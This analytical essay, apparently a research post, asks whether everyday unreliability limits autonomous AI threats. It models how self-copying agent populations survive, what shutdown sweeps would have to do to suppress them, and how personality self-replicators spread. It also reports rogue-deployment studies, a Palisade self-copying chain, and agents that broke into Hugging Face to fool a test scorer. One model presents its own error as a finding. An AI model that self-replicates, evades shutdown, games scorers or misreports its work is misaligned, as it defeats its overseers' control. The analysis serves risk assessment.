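*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

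Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, it divided reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result in a similar way and at a similar cost;
- robustness, or whether it copes with broken tools, altered formats and reworded instructions;
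- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, or how often it breaks the rules and how much harm that does.

Twelve metrics cover these four parts, and the team designed them to be independent of accuracy. One is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and the metric is the average over all tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Imagine two agents that both succeed in 80% of their attempts. One succeeds four times out of five at every task, so it scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The other always succeeds at eight tasks in ten and always fails at the other two, so it scores 1. The second agent is much easier to rely on, because its owner can keep it away from the two tasks it can't do.

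Another metric, discrimination, measures how well an agent can tell its successes from its failures. After every task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They paired each success with each failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the agent had been more confident about the success. Suppose an agent was 90% and 70% confident about two tasks that succeeded, and 80% and 40% confident about two that failed. The success has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the score is 0.75. An agent that chose its confidence levels at random would score about 0.5.

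Discrimination differs from calibration, which measures how closely confidence matches average results. An agent that gets 80% of its jobs right and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it decide which jobs to check.

### Small gains, unevenly spread

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. The separate measures moved very differently.

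| Measure | Results for newer models |
|---|---|
| Getting the same result each time | Still low, with no dependable gain on both sets of tasks |
| Coping with failed tools and altered formats | Near the maximum, as for most older models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modestly better, but very uneven |
| Calibration | Noticeably better |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, but no better or even worse on GAIA |
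| Following rules | Far fewer violations |

Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so it varies more from one attempt to the next.

The small overall gain partly reflects how the team built the score. They left safety out of the total because an average can hide a rare disaster, but that also removed one of the measures that had improved most. Scores for coping with failed tools had little room to improve, since most models already did it well. The consistency score can also fall when an agent gets better. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now succeeds in three attempts out of five, its score for that task drops from 1 to 0.04.

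An agent that is nearly always right must also be consistent. If it averages 99% accuracy, its outcome consistency is at least 0.96, however its errors are spread. The low scores therefore mean that these agents were far from certain to succeed, even on tasks they could often do.

Some of the metrics matter more to a business than to a system trying to survive on its own. An airline needs its agent to respond the same way when a request is reworded, and an auditor may want it to follow the same steps every time. An agent that writes its own instructions and answers to nobody needs neither. But the most common violation on τ-bench, across all the models, was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would also be a problem for an agent that had to support itself.

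### Longer tasks at the same success rate

METR's evidence seems to give less reason to hope that unreliability will hold agents back. METR describes the trends in its 50% and 80% horizons as "very similar" and expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5 raised the record 50% horizon from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, and the record 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25. Both rose by about a quarter, though a single step this small could easily be noise.

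The 50% horizon has also been growing faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, put it at about 3.6 months (110 days) by November 2026. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates the same rate from METR's enlarged task suite.

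| Model | When METR published the result | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026, from a test in March | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

Individual time horizons are much less certain than their rate of growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.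 The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time too.

Equal growth in the 50% and 80% horizons may also be weaker evidence than it looks that reliability has kept up with capability. In a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it passes through the 2-to-30-minute range later. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, still within that range, while its 50% horizon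 was already beyond it. The 80% horizon may have kept up for a time partly because it was easier to extend.

### Why the old tests stopped at 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. The suite needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, because the 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Once an agent completes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond them and has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve.

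Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new round of measurements that METR published in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and found that the exponential trend continued, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But the lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week is a rougher figure than GPT-5's two hours.

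### Why both findings can be true

An agent can make rapid progress at completing longer tasks at the same success rate but very little at completing short tasks almost every time. This can happen if some of its errors are unrelated to task length.

A small change to METR's curve shows how. Suppose an agent fails 3% of all tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction. On the rest, its success follows METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

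$$p(t) = \frac{0.97}{1 + t/h}$$

Solving for $t$ gives a 50% horizon of $0.94h$ and an 80% horizon of about $0.21h$. If $h$ grows tenfold, both horizons grow tenfold, consistent with METR's similar trends for the two. But the agent has no 99% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 97%, even on the shortest task.

The difference is very large for repetitive work. The next table compares this agent with one whose errors all depend on task length, using the earlier example of paying 200 bills that take five minutes each. All the figures are calculated.

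| $h$ | 80% horizon with the extra 3% of errors | All 200 bills right, without the extra errors | All 200 bills right, with the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 26 minutes | 0.03% | almost 0 |
| 20 hours | 4.3 hours | 44% | 0.1% |
| 200 hours | 43 hours | 92% | 0.2% |

Without the extra errors, longer horizons also make the agent more reliable at small jobs, and two tenfold increases take it from hopeless to good at paying bills. METR's expectation about higher success rates implies roughly this. With the extra errors, the agent still can't pay all the bills even when its 80% horizon reaches a full working week.

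Trends at 50% and 80% success rates can't show which of these hypothetical agents is closer to real ones. To find out, researchers have to give real agents very easy tasks many times and count the failures.

### Errors on easy tasks

The repeated runs by Rabanser and colleagues give a partial answer. GAIA's tasks range from simple lookups to jobs that need several tools used together. The team found no systematic link between a task's difficulty and how much reworded instructions, broken tools or altered formats hurt agents' performance. Some errors, like the extra 3% in the example, may therefore have little to do with how demanding the task is.

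As tasks got harder, some agents became less consistent and others became more consistent, although an agent that fails every hard task also counts as consistent. Five attempts at a task will usually miss an error that happens once in a hundred attempts, so these tests can't show how often an agent would fail at a job as easy as paying a bill.

Success rates on a fixed task can nevertheless rise very quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 leading models won more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Six months earlier, even the best models had trouble winning. A run involves a long series of choices and ends for good if the character dies, so winning takes some of the sustained care that an unattended agent needs. But a model that loses up to one run in ten is still far from near-certain success.

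### Real work in late 2026

Tests based on real jobs show a wider gap between capability and dependable work. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for a human employee. The work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

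In one mundane failure, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low in a small experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models instead of noticing its own mistake.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of benchmark results. A model can evidently lead on benchmarks and still produce work that somebody has to check and correct.

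All-or-nothing scoring can hide partial progress, however. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A model can go from meeting 65% of a task's requirements to meeting 95% and still not be safe to trust with the task, then pass the standard with one more small improvement.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own staff's real work. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If he is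 right, the trends on METR's tasks are a poor guide to how fast agents are becoming reliable at real work.

But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam himself discusses. Under the curve above, with no other errors, an agent's 80% horizon is $0.25h$. If 15% of the tasks that employees assign are impossible, it falls to about $0.06h$, and if 20% are impossible, it falls to zero. Employees probably do assign some impossible tasks, so a very short horizon doesn't necessarily mean the agents are careless.

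Much of the remaining difficulty seems to involve judgment. In Epoch's October tests, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks. METR's November update included tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, such as designing a new test for AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness of AI's abilities "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

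That would count against the claim that everyday reliability is the limit, because it would mean that agents already had the mundane skills and lacked a more impressive one. GPT-6 Astra's botched experiment makes this hard to accept in full. Mollick was also describing a person who uses a model and looks at what it produces. That person hardly notices an error rate of one in a hundred, while an agent working alone may make several such errors a day.

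ORGWorld, a new benchmark, is a closer test of working alone. Agents go through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. A failed day would not usually stop an agent from operating, but the agent would have to find and fix what went wrong the next day.

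## Can numbers, helpers or a privileged position replace reliability?

Claude Fable 5.2 failed about three in ten of its simulated workdays, so even one of the best agents makes mistakes that matter. But unreliability limits an AI threat only if nothing else can make up for it, and several things might. An agent could retry until it succeeds, or there could be so many copies that losing most of them hardly matters. People could run agents and repair them. Agents inside an AI company could use computers and accounts the company already pays for.

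### Trying again

Suppose an agent succeeds at some job 10% of the time, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance that $n$ attempts all fail is $0.9^n$, so the agent's chance of succeeding at least once is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

With 22 attempts, this comes to 90%. Software can keep trying and attempts often take few resources, so by this reasoning an agent hardly needs to be reliable.

The calculation assumes that failures do no lasting harm. Suppose each attempt also has a chance $f$ of ending in an irreversible failure, such as a closed account. An agent that keeps trying until one or the other happens will succeed with probability

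$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + f}$$

That is 91% if $f$ is 1%, 67% if it is 5% and 50% if it is 10%, and further attempts can't raise it. A failed attempt to install a program usually wastes only time, so an agent can retry freely, but it can't always take back a payment or an email to a customer.

The agent also has to know when it has succeeded, or it may stop after a failed attempt or repeat a task it has already completed. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) examines a policy that resets and retries a task until a check confirms success or the agent runs out of attempts. Programmers often have such a check, but bookkeepers may not, and agents seldom catch a mistake when nothing is visibly broken.

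Attempts at the same task also tend to end the same way. Huang reordered existing runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to estimate how much retrying would help. The agent completed 59.7% of the tasks with one attempt and 70.0% with up to four. Four independent attempts at equally hard tasks would have completed 97%. The easy tasks succeed early, so the later attempts go mostly to hard ones. The cost per completed task rose from about $0.70 to $1.32, which implies that each extra completion cost nearly $5, seven times as much as one on the first attempt.

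Stronger models show the same pattern. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 software repairs, and *Bank-World* (2026) gave them eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks.

| Model and test | Passed on every attempt | Passed on some attempts | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, software repairs | 138 | 44 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, software repairs | 132 | 66 | 52 |
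| A Gemini model, banking | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| A Claude Opus model, banking | 6 | 11 | 8 |

Retrying could help only with the tasks in the middle column. It would help the Gemini model a great deal, because that model passed 19 banking tasks at least once but none of them every time. However, a real bank won't restore the accounts between attempts, as a benchmark can.

Some of the tasks in the last column might be solved with more attempts. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) points out that a task with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Its small coding agent never solved 83 of 128 tasks in eight runs each. If all 83 had a 10% success rate, another eight runs would have solved about 47 of them. Two modified versions of the agent made those eight extra runs and solved seven of the tasks. This suggests that 22 attempts would have achieved very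 little on most of them.

Trying different models may work better than rerunning the same one. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 198 of the software repairs at least once. Adding Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon raised the total to 226, but also tripled the number of attempts.

An agent that chooses its own line of business can drop the tasks it always fails, unless they are essential. For example, an agent without a passport will fail however many times it tries if it needs an account with a provider that requires an identity check.

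### Many copies

A population can survive even though each of its members eventually fails, as every animal species does. Biologists describe this with the birth-death model. Suppose each copy of an agent starts new working copies at an average rate of $b$ per day and fails for good at an average rate of $d$ per day, independently of all the others. If a copy makes another every 20 days on average and lasts 30 days on average, then $b = 1/20$ and $d = 1/30$. Each copy makes 1.5 others in its lifetime, and the expected number of copies after $t$ days, starting from one, is

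$$e^{(b-d)t} = e^{t/60}$$

The expected population doubles every 42 days. But a line that starts with one copy may still die out, because the founder can fail before it has made another. Let $x$ be the probability that this line eventually dies out. The first thing to happen is either a failure, with probability $d/(b+d) = 0.4$, or a new copy, with probability 0.6. If it is a new copy, there are now two separate lines, and both have to die out. Therefore

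$$x = 0.4 + 0.6x^2$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3. The smaller one, which equals $d/b$, is the chance that one founder's line dies out. Ten founders start ten separate lines, so the chance that all of them die out is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 0.02.

Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, give the same formula for a new epidemic. There, each patient infects an average of $R_0$ others, and the outbreak fades out with probability

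$$\left(\frac{1}{R_0}\right)^{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of people infected at the start. If $R_0$ is 1 or less, the outbreak always fades out. In the same way, if copies of an agent make others every 20 days but last only 15, each makes 0.75 others on average and the line always dies out, however many founders it has. With one founder, it would last about 28 days on average.

These figures, all calculated, show how the result depends on the two rates.

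| Average time to make a copy | Average lifespan | Line dies out, one founder | Line dies out, ten founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 15 days | always | always |
| 20 days | 30 days | 67% | 2% |
| 20 days | 60 days | 33% | 0.002% |
| 1 day | 2 days | 50% | 0.1% |

The last row is the most troubling for anyone who relies on agents being careless. An agent that takes one action a minute and lasts 30 days on average has a one in 43,200 chance of failing at each action. For an agent that lasts two days on average, the chance is one in 2,880. The second agent is 15 times more likely to fail at each action, but its line of copies is more likely to survive because it copies itself so quickly. Numbers can therefore replace a lot of reliability if agents can copy themselves quickly and with few resources.

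How easily an agent can add copies of itself depends on how it gets its computers. An agent that pays rent has to earn enough to support a second copy before it starts one. An agent that takes over other people's machines, as Palisade's did on a practice server, doesn't have to save up first, but it has to keep finding machines it can break into. Either kind of agent also needs some everyday reliability to make copies that work. In the Shanghai termination test, Gemini 2.5 Flash made plenty of copies but seldom one that would last.

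The model also assumes there is always room for more copies. In the 20-and-30-day case, the lines that survive a year would average about 1,300 copies each. If all the copies sold the same service, they would compete with each other for customers long before then.

Reliability matters most at the beginning. Tremblay (2026) explains in *Stochastic extinction* that a small population can die out by chance even if it grows on average. One closed account could end a line that has only one copy, but a line that reaches ten copies has the same prospects as one that started with ten.

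A population also doesn't have to depend on any one member. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that copied itself for up to seven generations on an isolated network. It had no central controller that defenders could remove to stop it from spreading. Each experiment lasted only seven days, so the results don't show how a population would fare over months of paying its own expenses.

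### When copies fail together

The figure of 2% for ten founders depends on their failing independently. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, though, and often the same instructions. If they all misread a provider's new payment rules, they will all lose their accounts in the same week. Suppose there is a 20% chance of some shared fault that destroys every copy. The chance that ten founders' lines all die out is then

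$$0.2 + 0.8 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.21$$

A thousand founders would hardly do better, because extra copies can't bring the figure below 0.2.

Nobody seems to have measured how often copies of an agent fail together at everyday upkeep, but research on forecasting gives an idea of how similar their errors can be. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions. They tended to be right or wrong together, and as a group had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

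Ten agents running on different models would have been worth about 2.2 independent forecasters, a small improvement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that different models make similar mistakes, especially if they come from the same company or are large. Copies that run separate businesses would probably fail less uniformly than agents answering identical questions, since they would have different customers and notes. They would still share blind spots, such as trusting forged documents.

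A coordinated shutdown is another way for copies to fail together. A cloud provider might find a pattern in how the copies behave and close every matching account at once. Hermann and Pfaffelhuber (2018), in *Markov branching processes with disasters*, add events of this kind to the birth-death model. Disasters arrive at random at an average rate of $\kappa$ per day, and each copy survives a disaster with probability $p$, independently of the others. The population is certain to die out eventually if

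$$b - d \leq \kappa \ln \frac{1}{p}$$

The left-hand side is the population's growth rate, and the right-hand side is the average rate at which disasters cut it back. If each copy makes another every 20 days and lasts 30 days, on average, the population grows tenfold in 138 days. A sweep that removes 90% of the copies cancels that growth, so sweeps every 138 days on average are enough to end the population.

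| Share of copies removed by each sweep | Longest average gap between sweeps, 20-and-30-day line | Longest average gap, 1-and-2-day line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42 days | 1.4 days |
| 90% | 138 days | 4.6 days |
| 99% | 276 days | 9.2 days |

Defenders could probably manage a sweep every four months. Sweeps every four or five days would require providers in many countries to work together almost continuously, so a line that copies itself quickly is much harder to suppress.

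Even a population that is certain to die out may take a long time to do so. If sweeps removed 90% of the slower line every 60 days on average, more than twice as often as needed to make extinction certain, the chance that any copies remained would in the long run halve only about every 200 days. The model also gives every copy the same chance of surviving a sweep. But the survivors would tend to be the copies hardest to find, and their descendants might inherit whatever protected them. Sweeps could then become less effective unless defenders found new ways to identify the copies.

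### People who keep agents running

Many tasks that agents find hardest are easy for a person. Somebody with a passport can pass an identity check in a few minutes and then leave the account to the agent for months. People did this sort of work for the OpenLife agents.

In the birth-death model, a helper could let a population of agents grow without making them more reliable. Copies that last 15 days and make a new one every 20 days always die out eventually. If a person promptly revives half of the copies that fail, the rate of permanent loss halves, as though copies lasted 30 days, and the population can grow.

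Reviving copies would take little work at first. If ten copies each fail every 15 days, there is a failure about every 36 hours, and the helper would have to revive half of the failed copies. With 1,300 copies there would be about 87 failures a day, and reviving half of them would be a full-time job for several people. A helper could keep a line going through its most fragile period, but a large population would need either a sizeable organisation or agents that could repair each other.

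A helper is less useful for catching mistakes before they become fatal. In the three-state model, an unrepaired error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal at each step, so an agent that never recovers by itself fails about 20 steps after going wrong. At one action a minute, a person would have to step in within about 20 minutes. Somebody who checks in once a week can reopen an account or top up a balance afterwards, but won't prevent many failures.

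People might help an agent for money, out of sympathy or curiosity, or because it has deceived them. Criminals have a more obvious motive. A gang that runs agents for fraud doesn't need them to be self-sufficient, because its members can open accounts and deal with whatever goes wrong.

An operation with human helpers could do a lot of harm, even though it doesn't count as autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). But police can arrest a helper, banks can freeze a helper's money, and an operation that depends on one person may end when that person loses interest. Helpers allow unreliable agents to be dangerous sooner, but in a form that existing law enforcement is better equipped to handle.

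### Copying a personality instead of a model

Agents can also make copying easier by not copying the model. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post by the LessWrong writer eggsyntax, describes agents that would spread by copying only their prompts and memory. Its example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold in which a few text files define each agent's character, instructions and memories. These files total about 50 kilobytes, whereas the weights of a large model can fill a terabyte. A copy of the files on another computer, running in the same scaffold and calling the same model, is in effect a second copy of the agent.

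This removes several obstacles that agents face in tests of self-replication. The agent doesn't have to obtain weights or find a machine with expensive graphics chips, and it has far less data to move. In the birth-death model, the time to make a copy could fall from weeks to minutes, if the agent could pay for the copy.

OpenClaw also supplies some of the persistence that an agent might lack. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the software wakes each agent about every 30 minutes and puts key files into the text that the model reads. Ordinary software does this automatically, so the model doesn't have to remember to do it. An agent that has lost track of its work therefore has about 48 chances a day to resume it.

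Persistence of this kind costs money, as OpenLife's five-minute wake-ups showed. Waking an agent also doesn't correct errors in its files. An agent that has wrongly recorded a bill as paid will read the same false record every half hour.

The main weakness of a personality self-replicator is that it doesn't have its own model. In a comment on the post, eggsyntax expects the early ones to call leading commercial models over the internet. They would depend on a provider, like the self-sovereign agents that pay for each call. An agent that copies itself this way avoids a difficult technical job but has to keep paying bills, which makes bookkeeping more important.

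Openly available models weaken this reply. As they improve, eggsyntax expects personality self-replicators to gradually become agents that run their own models, which would need chips but no model provider. Copies could also spread over several providers, so that one company's refusal wouldn't stop all of them. In either case, the population would probably do less harm than one running on a stronger model, and eggsyntax compares the danger to that of computer viruses.

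### Agents inside an AI company

A rogue deployment inside an AI company would not need to find customers or pay rent, and its agents could reach the company's systems through employees' accounts.

METR studied this possibility in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

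The "motive" METR meant was to finish a task, or appear to have finished it, not to take over. Agents facing hard tasks often cheated or overstepped their instructions for this reason, and extra computing power would help them achieve that goal. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

Rogue deployments are easier to start than to sustain, which at first looks like good evidence that reliability is the limit. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that to last for weeks, an agent has to get "a long chain of things right without a single catastrophic mistake". It has to keep its access working and its backup copies running, and the traces it leaves in the company's records have to be consistent with each other. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model, expected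 the company to catch such an agent within days, or weeks at most.

However, METR also found that agents were much weaker at tasks that called for strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. Rein drew up 32 strategies for a rogue agent, half of them effective, and Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which ones were. An agent that picks a bad strategy will fail however carefully it carries it out. Agents inside a company therefore lacked at least two skills, reliability and the kind of strategic skill that people usually worry about.

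A privileged position also creates new work for an agent. An agent renting a server from a cloud company is one customer among millions, and nobody looks at it closely as long as it pays. An agent inside an AI company has no bills to pay, but it has to avoid notice by the people best qualified to recognise it, which may be harder. It doesn't automatically get the model's weights either, because access to them at Anthropic and OpenAI requires approval from two people, according to 80,000 Hours.

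The report also includes a small test of whether an agent can support itself. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days and internet access, with instructions to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. Four days is a short time to start a business, but the OpenLife agents earned almost nothing in a much longer time. An agent that can start a small rogue deployment may still depend entirely on its host for money.

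METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". The models it studied predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so agents may have been able to do more by December than METR found in the spring.

### What 1,200 agents did together

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how far agents can get when there are many of them and they have a host's resources. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

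OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, intending them to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that the test's designers didn't know were impossible. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it pass them anyway.

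The incident is strong evidence that a group can keep a project going for longer than any of its members lasts. Agents' runs ended all the time, but their messages remained, and new agents carried on from them. About ten hours after starting the main message board, one agent handed its research to a new agent, which then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents took on experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the results. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes that the agents' projects lasted several agent "lifetimes".

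Dividing a long task among many agents leaves each with far fewer steps to complete. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face's timeline contains about 17,600 autonomous actions over four and a half days. A single agent would need a chance of failure below one in 25,000 per action to have an even chance of getting through a chain that long. Split among 700 agents, the total is about 25 actions each. The action and agent counts come from separate investigations and may not cover the same activity, but they suggest that no agent needed to be nearly that reliable. When one agent failed, others could use what it had learned.

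The agents also shared a mistaken belief. They quickly found a way to produce the answers that the test required, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. For much of the following days, hundreds of agents worked on getting around the nonexistent check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. None of them corrected the mistake for the group, and adding more agents made the project larger without making its central assumption more likely to be true.

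The group did not reach its goal either. When the period METR studied ended on 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer. They had developed rules for sharing equipment and dividing up work, but sometimes fell into conflict. Their persistence may have come partly from the main model involved, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent", so other models might have given up sooner.

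The break-in provides much less evidence about whether agents can support themselves, since OpenAI was paying for the computers. OpenAI also supplied the births in the birth-death model, because new agents joined the group when it launched more runs on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons METR couldn't establish. By that morning, every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified was gone. The attack soon faded, partly because it had found little that helped with the scorer. Messages and successors had kept the work going while new runs were arriving, but the agents had no way to replace themselves when new runs stopped arriving.

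They also seem to have failed at the mundane task of opening accounts. On 10 July, agents began trying to sign up with Hugging Face, and OpenAI told METR that it had not observed any success. The next day, agents in the same group were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. This fits the pattern of agents that can hack before they can sign up for things, though the failure to open accounts didn't stop the break-in. The lack of accounts would be a bigger obstacle for a group trying to last for months.

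METR's investigation has gaps. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. They also didn't examine what happened after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems. At the end of August, Cotra thought agents would probably be able to establish a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months.

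## How did forecasts of autonomous AI threats fare?

Cotra's August forecast about rogue deployments runs until the end of February 2027, so nobody can score it yet. The deadlines for several older forecasts about autonomous AI have passed, and those forecasts offer a rough test of whether everyday reliability is the limiting skill. If it is, forecasters who ignored unreliability should have expected trouble too early and been less accurate than those who allowed for it.

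There is little evidence so far on how accurate these forecasts were. Some of the estimates come from only a few forecasters, and several predictions run to 2027 or later. Forecasters also had different events in mind. An agent can copy itself to another machine in an hour, but keeping the copy running takes months of earning money and paying bills, so a forecast about copying is little help in predicting whether the copy will last.

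### Has any AI system supported itself at large?

There was no publicly documented case by early December 2026, and in October Sourbut still described a full escape as hypothetical. The nearest cases fell short because researchers paid the OpenLife agents' costs and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers.

Air and colleagues at Palisade tested whether an AI model could copy itself across a chain of ordinary machines. They started an openly available model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a machine in Canada and gave it a single prompt. The model broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy to one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. But the researchers had rented all four machines, made the targets easy to break into, and arranged for each copy to find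 the next machine. They ended the experiment once the third copy was running, so no copy had to pay for anything.

A self-supporting system could exist without anyone having reported it. If somebody launched an agent with a working payment card and then forgot about it, it would look to its suppliers like any other customer. A careless agent is easier to notice, because people may complain about missed payments and duplicate orders. So the lack of reports is decent evidence against a large population of careless agents, but much weaker evidence against a few careful ones.

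### Forecasts about copying

Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events. In March 2023 it opened the question *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* ARC is the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the 2023 pilot. The question attracted 106 forecasters, who by late 2024 put the chance at 1.8%.

The forecasters were almost certainly right. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was just over two hours, and in Palisade's tests it failed all 47 attempts it did not refuse. But the low forecast of 1.8% doesn't show which skill the forecasters thought GPT-5 would lack. They may only have doubted that the group would test the model and publish a finding. One negative result also can't show that 1.8% was a good estimate. If the true chance had been 20%, the answer would still have been no four times out of five.

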